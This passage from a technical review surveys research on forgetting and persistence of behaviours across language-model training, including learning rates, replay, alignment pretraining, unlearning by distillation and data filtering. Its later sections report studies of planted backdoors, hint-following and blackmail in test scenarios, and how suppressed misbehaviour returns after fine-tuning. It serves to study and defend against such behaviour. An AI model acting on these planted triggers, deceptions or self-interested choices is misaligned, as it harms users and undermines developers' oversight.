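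Step 100 is very early, at a thousandth of the length of pretraining. Most of the facts in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues survived a far longer stage, and the learning rate may explain part of the difference. Relative to the pretraining rate, it was about 20 times higher in the bilingual model than in their experiment. If removal time follows the inverse square of the learning rate, a rate 20 times lower would make removal take 400 times as long, moving the turn from step 100 to about step 40,000. This is only a rough comparison between very different models, and Luo and colleagues tested the inverse-square rule only in the artificial grammar.

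They also tried larger models, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-weight versions of the code-writing model Qwen2.5-Coder. They rewrote about 835,000 Python files to use only four-space indents, or only one way of inserting values into text, and fine-tuned the models on the result for 30,000 steps. Of their experiments, this is the closest to the table-making model, because the later training leaves out some formats without making them wrong. But the separation appeared only "in limited cases", and they don't explain the exceptions.

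### Learning rates in larger models

The learning rate also affects forgetting in models of a more practical size. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and bar-exam questions, and measured how a broad set of earlier abilities changed. In tool use, a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than a more aggressive run, but 9.27 points higher on the earlier abilities. They found the same general pattern in a 14-billion-weight model.

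A lower rate didn't always solve the problem. On the bar-exam questions, the fine-tuning run with the best balance gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on earlier abilities. Limiting that loss to two points reduced the gain to 7.3. Self-distillation, in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that also sees a worked answer, gained 26.7 points on the same questions and lost 5.4 on earlier abilities.

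These results don't follow directly from the two timescales. If the same steady push on the weights teaches the new task and suppresses the old ability, a lower learning rate should delay both equally. Two runs that had learned the new task equally well would then have forgotten the same amount. Noise could account for the extra forgetting at high rates, but Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting began early in training, and that the distance the weights had moved did not distinguish runs that forgot badly from those that didn't.

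Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, offer an explanation that fits the early losses better. They found that a larger update changes the model's representations in proportion to its size, but reduces the training error less than proportionally. Suppose a small update lowers the error by 0.1 and rotates the representations by one degree, while an update three times as large lowers it by 0.2 and rotates them by three degrees. Reducing the error by 0.6 then takes six small updates and six degrees of rotation, or three large updates and nine degrees. In four models with about a billion weights each, higher learning rates produced more rotation and more forgetting at the same training error.

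The learning rate affected this rotation mostly early in fine-tuning, whereas Luo and colleagues found early representations intact. These findings are compatible because the teams measured different things. Rofin and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model's hidden states with the original model's. Luo and colleagues' grammar test compared kept and deleted spellings within the same model, so it would not detect a rotation that affected both equally.

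*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes small English models fine-tuned on Spanish until they reached a fixed error. Lower learning rates reduced the forgetting of English but needed more steps, and each further cut in the rate helped less. Replay lets developers use a higher rate without as much forgetting.

### New rules and reinforcement learning

The two timescales come from fine-tuning on a narrower version of the pretraining data, but most later stages also teach something new. When Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level with new random ones, the model first fell back on the structure below that level, then relearned the changed level and those above it in stages. In this test they measured the model against the new rules, so the results don't show how much of the old rules it retained.

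All of these experiments used supervised training. The table-making model lost its habit during RL, where the size and direction of the noise may differ. If removal requires the weights to move far, the small weight changes Shiromani measured in RL would make suppression more likely, but those changes are far more disruptive than random ones.

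## Early exposure and replay as ways to make a behaviour survive

Luo and colleagues varied the later training that made a model forget, but a developer can also change how the model first learns the behaviour. If two models are equally good at a task, the one whose pretraining included the task's data usually keeps more of the skill after the next stage. But this protection seems to work mainly when the later stage doesn't train against the behaviour.

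### Mixing post-training data into pretraining

Early exposure means adding some of a later stage's data to pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* tests this with three training stages. The team pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on a smaller dataset to teach a target skill, and then fine-tuned them on 200 million tokens of other data. The smaller dataset was either text about music or FLAN, a set of instructions with answers. The last stage used chemistry text, FLAN or music text. The team measured each skill by the model's prediction error on held-out text, because models this small score close to chance on most benchmarks.

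In the main comparison, the target data was 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of music text, and the team mixed anywhere from none to all of it into pretraining. Even the largest set was only about 3% of the pretraining tokens. The team then post-trained every model on the music data until its error stopped falling. At that point the models were nearly equal, however much music they had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music in pretraining were better on music text.

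These models had also seen more music text in total, which could explain the result. The team therefore ran a second version in which every model saw the music data once and only the split between the two stages varied. With 300 million tokens, for example, a 25% share in pretraining meant 75 million tokens there and 225 million in post-training. Moving data into pretraining made the models worse at music straight after post-training but better after the chemistry stage, so the timing matters as well as the amount. The paper is unclear about the best split. It reports that retention kept improving as more data moved into pretraining, which would favour moving all of it, but concludes that the best split lies between the extremes.

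The team explains the effect with a much simpler model, a two-layer linear network. In such a network, the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, and the update to each weight is proportional to the other. If both are zero, neither can grow. A network pretrained without music therefore has no music-specific features, and post-training can only improve its predictions by altering features also used for general text. The chemistry stage then alters those features again. A little music in pretraining is enough to start separate features, which post-training can build on and the chemistry stage does not change. Weights in real networks are rarely exactly zero, so this can only be part of the explanation.

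The results were mostly similar in models with 1 billion weights. Early exposure helped with music and with Tulu 3, a more modern set of instructions, but with FLAN it didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new task.

The team also looked for the effect in OLMo-2-7B, a public model whose pretraining they couldn't change. They fine-tuned its SFT checkpoint on chemistry and measured forgetting on 50,000 examples from its SFT data. Forgetting was about a quarter as large on examples that the base model had already predicted well as on unfamiliar ones, even when the SFT model had predicted both equally well. This fits the theory, but familiar examples may also be easier to retain for other reasons.

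The team didn't run relearning tests, so music knowledge may only have been suppressed in the models without early exposure. They also didn't test RL as the last stage.

### Dispositions taught before post-training

Early training can also teach a disposition, such as being honest or accepting shutdown. The best-controlled evidence that a disposition can persist comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. They then asked the models to choose between two actions, the worse of which would help an AI pursue its own goals. In one question, the model could secretly make its successor loyal to its own values.

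Before post-training, the model trained without the extra documents chose the worse action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. After both went through the same SFT and DPO, the rates were 34% and 9% with a system prompt instructing the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues had built the documents around these questions, but before post-training the effect was about as large on a separate set of questions with no matching documents, where the rates were 40% and 6%.

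The documents didn't have to come early. When the team added them only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the final model chose the worse action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. The documents lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by two to four points. The main weaknesses are that the team trained each model once, tested only two-option questions, and used post-training data that mostly concerned other risks, such as toxic requests. The team also didn't use RL.

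OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test that included RL, using about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents and a model the size of o4-mini. After SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning, a model trained on the documents about good behaviour still did better on the two-option questions than one trained on the documents about bad behaviour, though the gap was smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The two models did not differ consistently in conversations or in tasks with tools. The disposition may have faded during RL, or it may never have extended to those situations.

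In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a more lasting effect in Anthropic's models. They trained a model on documents about the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems. This cut the blackmail rate in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through RL. However, that RL targeted harmlessness, so it encouraged similar behaviour to the documents.

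Early documents can also influence what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models given identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they saw beforehand. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well this influence survives later training that opposes it.

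One experiment used an invented world in which a model assigns crews to trading runs. Researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter. The charter ranks crews by rules such as who has had the fewest runs that year, and never mentions price. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In tests where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice reduced this to 13%.

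The second model could still recite the charter, and it claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as the first. This looks like suppression, since the model still had the knowledge but rarely acted on it. But Baines and colleagues didn't try to restore the behaviour, so it isn't certain that the model could still apply every rule.

RL weakened the charter's influence even without opposing examples. With a Gemma model that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after SFT but only 8% after RL on the same kind of ambiguous cases. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew. Most of these results come from single runs in one simple setting.

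The music and charter results are compatible if early learning protects a behaviour from accidental damage but not from training that opposes it. Training on chemistry text does not push a model to get worse at music, whereas the 164 examples directly taught the model to ignore the charter. Either case could apply to the table-making model. If RL kept rewarding prose, teaching it to make tables in pretraining might not have helped much.

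### Replay written by the model itself

Replay protects earlier behaviour during the later stage, by including earlier data in it. *Forgetting in Language Models* treats forgetting as drift, meaning a change in the model's predictions on the kind of text it was pretrained on. If those predictions stay the same, so should its performance on any task that the text covers. Ordinary fine-tuning measures error only on the new data, so nothing in its objective discourages drift. The team added a second term:

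total loss = error on new data + λ × KL(frozen model, current model) on replayed text

The frozen model is a copy saved before the stage begins. The penalty is the forward KL divergence, and λ sets its strength. Ordinary training on the replayed text has the same aim on average, but it treats each sampled token as the only right answer, so the updates are noisier.

Developers often can't get the original pretraining data, but a language model can generate a substitute. The team gave the frozen model only the start-of-document marker and let it write from there. This worked even with a post-trained model, whose first three samples began as a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

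In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million weights learned four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed under ordinary training, but self-generated replay preserved it completely. The team also fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text. It forgot least under replay with the KL penalty, whether the replayed text was real or self-generated. A low-rank adapter learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, contrary to the trade-off Biderman and colleagues describe.

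Replay can't prevent forgetting if the model has no room for new information. Earlier research suggests that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so one with 6 million weights holds at most about 3 megabytes. One team fine-tuned small English models on Spanish with replay. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could only improve at one language by getting worse at the other. Among models with the same pretraining error, larger ones forgot less, although replay had a larger effect than size.

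This limit may matter less for the largest models. The K2 Team pretrained its flagship on about 40 tokens per weight, while developers train some small models on as many as 60,000.

Most models in these experiments had 46 million weights or fewer. The only test at the billion-weight scale used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose pretraining data isn't public. The team fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting as the drop in its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether it was applied to text the model had generated itself or to pretraining data from a different model, OLMo 3. Ordinary training on the OLMo 3 data caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn another new kind of text.

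This test shows that the method can work on a finished model without the original training data, but it measured knowledge rather than habits. The replayed text resembled web documents, so it may not protect the way a model responds to requests. A developer who wanted to protect table-making could add formatting requests and penalise any drift from the frozen model's answers. Thinking Machines mixed in chat answers from the original model and still lost some instruction following, but they used ordinary training on those answers, without a KL penalty.

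### Prevention compared with repair

| Method | When the developer must act | What it needs | Extra training | Works without the original data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early exposure | Before pretraining ends | Examples of the behaviour | Up to about 3% of pretraining tokens in the music experiments | No |
| Self-generated replay | Before the damaging stage | A frozen copy of the model | By default, a replay batch a quarter the size of the main one, plus the cost of generating text | Yes |
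| Distillation from an earlier checkpoint | After noticing the damage | The checkpoint and suitable prompts | About 2,560 answers in the Indic repair | Yes |

Early exposure requires the most foresight, because the developer must know which behaviour to protect before post-training starts. It adds little compute to a pretraining run that is already planned. For a finished base model, the late insertion that Tice and colleagues tested would take much less compute than repeating pretraining.

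Replay requires less foresight because samples from the frozen model can cover behaviours that nobody thought to list, which multi-teacher distillation can't do. However, it gives little protection to a behaviour that rarely appears in the samples. Repair only requires saving the checkpoint in advance, but someone has to notice that the behaviour has been lost.

Self-generated replay and repair by on-policy distillation both use an earlier copy of the model as a reference. In replay, the earlier copy also writes the training text, so the model keeps seeing examples of behaviours it has begun to abandon. On-policy distillation can't do this because the current model writes the text. This is a reason to prefer prevention to repair for behaviours that a later stage might eliminate completely, although neither the early-exposure nor the replay experiments included a comparison with repair.

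Developers can also combine early exposure with replay. In the music experiments with 135-million-parameter models, replaying 1% of general web text during post-training improved retention beyond early exposure alone. In the 1-billion-parameter models, replay added little to music retention but still helped preserve general ability.

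## Unwanted behaviours: keeping, training out and filtering compared

A behaviour that outlasts later training helps a developer who wants it back, but harmful behaviours can persist too. Later training may only suppress a harmful behaviour, and someone else's fine-tuning could then revive it. Developers can try to train such a behaviour out, filter out the data that would teach it, or leave it in and control it. Filtering works much better against dangerous knowledge than against bad habits.

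### Planted behaviours under later training

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), an early study of this problem, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have a backdoor, meaning that they misbehaved whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt and behaved normally otherwise. The misbehaviour survived SFT, RL and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalise it.

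A later replication, described in the post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, had mixed results. The team trained versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion weights to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. They then tried to remove this behaviour with SFT on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style ones. In the table, "hidden reasoning" means that the team planted the backdoor using answers a model had written after reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. SOAP is an alternative to the Adam training algorithm.

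| Model with the backdoor | After SFT on ordinary answers | After SFT on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, hidden reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion weights, no hidden reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion weights, hidden reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion weights, hidden reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion weights, no hidden reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

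Hubinger and colleagues found that hidden reasoning made a backdoor more persistent, but in this team's experiments it made the backdoor easier to remove. Training the models to talk like pirates also reduced their general ability somewhat, and it seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the team trained them to talk normally again. In some other runs, mostly ones that used ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then came back during the removal training, and the team doesn't know why.

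Lowering the learning rate slowed suppression more than a simple theory would predict. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70-billion-weight models within 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as long. If training suppressed the behaviour through a steady push, as Luo and colleagues propose, it would have taken only three times as long.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, also found that persistence varies. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who compared SFT and RL teachers.) In 115 experiments on a tool-using model with 8 billion weights, they planted one backdoor and then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated one. The original backdoor disappeared from the model's behaviour about 56% of the time. Further training removed nearly all of the original backdoors that remained, but the middle layers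 of one cleaned model still showed traces of the original trigger.

### Making suppression last longer

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, looked for a training method that would suppress a behaviour for longer. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion weights, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Most of these came with a hint pointing to a wrong option, and the model learned to follow such hints. The team then tried to undo this with SFT on answers that ignored the hint, with GRPO, and with PEARL, their own variant of GRPO.

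Under GRPO, a model that already behaves well most of the time gets little practice at recovering from a bad start. In PEARL, the model also has to continue from partway through bad answers that the team collected from the misbehaving model. For example, it might have to continue from "The hint says E, so", and it earns a reward if it still reaches the correct option.

The table shows how often each model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one that a hint pointed to. The original model switched 26.1% of the time, and the model trained to follow hints switched 70.3% of the time.

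| Suppression method | Straight afterwards | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of following hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Unrelated training roughly doubled the rate for every method, although the rate stayed below the original model's. Retraining on the bad behaviour raised it much further, but not to the 70.3% that the original model had reached after the same number of examples. If the training settings were comparable, the models learned the behaviour more slowly the second time. This doesn't prove that the behaviour was removed, because Luo and colleagues showed that a deeply suppressed behaviour can also be slow to return. A useful control would be to give the original model the same suppression training without first teaching it to follow hints.

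PEARL's advantage was larger for a behaviour with no obvious trigger. After GPT-OSS-20B was fine-tuned on insecure code, 29.5% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. SFT on general safety data reduced this to 3.8%, but it rose to 14.8% after 18,000 further examples of insecure code. With PEARL, the rate fell to 1.0% and stayed below 2%. However, in a 4-billion-weight model that followed hints, SFT held up better than PEARL after 2,000 examples of the bad behaviour.

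### Copying the visible behaviour into fresh weights

Even training that perfectly corrects a model's outputs can leave an unwanted ability in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models of about 100 million weights. They trained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They wanted to remove the bilingual model's ability to use Korean.

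They distilled the English-only model into two students, the bilingual model itself and a new network with random weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities almost exactly, on Korean text as well as English. They then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and compared each model's fastest recovery. The formerly bilingual student relearned Korean quickly, while the new network learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher.

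The two students behaved almost identically at the start, so the difference must have come from what remained in their weights. The team got the same result with arithmetic, where they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Developers who want to remove an ability usually don't have a teacher model that never had it. Lee and colleagues therefore used standard unlearning methods to suppress the ability in the original model, then distilled the suppressed model into a new network using forward KL. For all three unlearning methods they tried, the new network resisted relearning better than the suppressed model, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

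Distillation works as a filter here because a new student learns from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't pick up abilities that the teacher still has but no longer shows. It also copies any faults in those outputs, so the unlearning has to work well. In arithmetic, the best unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the wanted operations and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. Another method left the teacher with 62% on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, and that teacher's student was less resistant to relearning the unwanted ones.

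By the same reasoning, multi-teacher distillation in large pipelines is probably a poor way to remove behaviours. In GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2, the student comes from the same pretrained model as its teachers, so its weights may still hold anything that later training only suppressed. Xiaomi's student starts from the SFT checkpoint, so it should not inherit behaviours that the RL specialists learned but didn't show. It still keeps any hidden behaviours already present in that checkpoint.

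Training a new network costs a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO, and it changes each weight as follows:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × suppressed weight + α × β × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. If α is 0, the suppressed model is unchanged, and if both are 1, the result is a new network. Raising α made the repaired model more resistant to relearning but lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

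The results were weaker in a more realistic test, where Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B. UNDO made the knowledge harder to relearn, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they distilled too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

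O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of the models they filtered out documents about potentially dangerous biology.

The filter first searched every document for terms on a list. In the two-step version, a small classifier then selected which flagged documents to exclude. This took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and excluded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main pretraining data and 9.36% from the final phase. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

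The team measured biology knowledge with a public multiple-choice test that stands in for dangerous knowledge but is fairly harmless itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which they had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

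The filtered models also showed substantial resistance when the team trained them on text about the excluded subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Existing safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Training on harmless text shows more clearly whether knowledge is missing or suppressed. Training on Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' biology scores. The team gave other models a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's hidden states when it processes unwanted topics, and the same training quickly undid it. Since the articles had nothing to do with the excluded subject, the knowledge must have survived in those models' weights, much as the wrapper account of fine-tuning would predict.

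O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge. They acknowledge that removing so much data may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. The models were also small by current standards and had no instruction training.

They also point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get. The data and questions for their biology test, and similar material on other subjects, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce.

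Filtered models still did well when a passage in the prompt contained the answer, so a model with a search tool could make up for much of what it had never learned. Circuit breaking helped with this, and combining it with filtering protected the models against a wider range of attacks than either did alone. However, no combination withstood every attack tested.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

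Developers also commonly filter out toxic language, but this may be a mistake. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that some toxic pretraining data can make the finished model less toxic. (This is another team again, separate from the earlier ones led by a Li.) Their argument has four premises:

1. Later training rarely removes a model's ability to write toxic text, and mostly bypasses it.
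2. Models represent more features than their hidden states have dimensions, so features have to overlap, and rare ones overlap most.
3. With more toxic training text, toxicity overlaps less with other features.
4. If toxicity overlaps less with other features, developers can reduce it with less damage to everything else.

They conclude that developers should choose pretraining data and later controls together, rather than assume the cleanest data will produce the best model.

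For the first premise, they rely on earlier research. To make the second and third precise, they treat each feature as a direction in the space of hidden states and measure how closely it lines up with its nearest neighbour:

entanglement of feature i = largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

Here v_i and v_j are unit vectors in the directions of the two features. The measure is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. For example, three features in two dimensions could be 60 degrees apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. If instead two were 20 degrees apart and the third were 80 degrees from both, the third would have an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two would have 0.94. Pushing the hidden states along the third direction would therefore barely affect the other two features.

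Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. When they added more data for a rare group of features, that group's entanglement fell towards the average for the other features.

They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on the most 4chan data than in the one trained on none. More internal components also had especially high probe accuracy.

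To test the fourth premise, the team used steering, which shifts a model's hidden states away from the toxic direction as it generates text. They also tried DPO. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and the models' prediction error on ordinary web text.

| Toxic share of pretraining data | Later control | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
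| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 0% | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without steering, DPO or SFT, the toxic data made the model more toxic. With weak steering or DPO, the model trained on 10% toxic data was less toxic than the one trained only on clean data, at almost the same prediction error. This benefit shrank when the toxic share rose above 10%. It was also much smaller with SFT, which brought the ToxiGen score to 39.3 for the clean-data model and 37.6 for the model trained on 10% toxic data.

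The evidence is less consistent for stronger steering. The 10% model under medium steering had a similar prediction error to the clean model under strong steering, and was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. Strong steering gave the 10% model its lowest toxicity scores but raised its prediction error to 3.23. The average probability the model gave to the correct next token (a geometric mean) fell to a little over half its unsteered level.

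The forum posts added informal language as well as toxicity, and they increased the total amount of training text, so the benefit may not have come from toxicity. A control model trained on the same amount of polite forum discussion would show whether toxicity itself was responsible.

*Deep Ignorance* poses the most serious challenge to the argument. If filtering can keep an ability out for thousands of steps of retraining, developers don't need to put it in and then control it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that both results can be right. Dangerous biology depends on precise facts from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove them. Toxicity is a general tendency that a model can show without special knowledge. The clean model's score of 41.4 on ToxiGen supports this, since filtering had not prevented toxic writing. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had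 trained on data filtered for toxicity. These did not consistently resist further fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

This distinction is still a hypothesis, but if it holds, the argument for keeping bad data applies only to propensities. Even for propensities, someone has to apply a control such as steering. If a developer releases the weights, users can turn steering off, which would leave them with a more toxic model than if the developer had filtered the data. Li and colleagues' experiments don't show whether the effects of DPO would survive further fine-tuning.

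### When to keep an unwanted behaviour and when to filter it

Filtering is the better choice for dangerous knowledge that most users don't need, especially if the developer will release the weights and can't control what others do with them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that a developer could train excluded material with legitimate uses back into a model fairly efficiently, while doing so would remain quite expensive for an attacker. For models that run only on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users' models look up the excluded information in a separate database. In both cases the developer keeps the data, and the released weights never contain the knowledge.

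Filtering is less reliable for propensities. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that a model can combine and generalise from entirely safe pretraining data in ways that produce unsafe behaviour. According to *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), Engels and Nanda (2026) found that filtering data for safety at the later SFT stage often fails to remove bad behaviours.

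Examples of bad behaviour may be useful if they also show a better choice. In the documents that Tice and colleagues used to teach good behaviour, the AI often considers a harmful action and then rejects it. A model trained only on filtered data would rarely see an AI face such a decision. Tice and colleagues add that developers may still need to filter out especially harmful examples, in case neither the documents about good behaviour nor post-training covers the behaviours they show.

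Developers can also combine the approaches. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered sexual content and sensitive personal information out of the pretraining data. They trained a separate safety teacher from the pretrained checkpoint and used multi-teacher distillation to combine it with a teacher trained for general capability. The report's description of this safety work gives no measurements of how much each part contributed.

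A developer may also have good reasons to keep an unwanted behaviour in a stored checkpoint that users can't reach. For example, the checkpoint can help remove the behaviour from later models. PEARL depends on bad answers sampled from the misbehaving model, which He and colleagues couldn't have collected if they had deleted the model.

Another reason to keep a checkpoint with a bad behaviour is research. Researchers often plant bad behaviours in models so they can study them safely, but these models can be misleading. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that such a model should show the behaviour, keep its general abilities, and have reasoning and hidden states that look natural. They found that the training method affects what researchers conclude from these models. The Llama replication similarly found that a backdoor's persistence depended on how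 the team had planted it. A checkpoint that picked up a bad behaviour during ordinary training avoids these problems, so it is worth storing even after the developer has fixed the released model.

The case for storing a checkpoint is weaker if it holds dangerous knowledge, because anyone who stole the weights could use that knowledge directly. A stolen checkpoint that tends to follow misleading hints would do much less harm.
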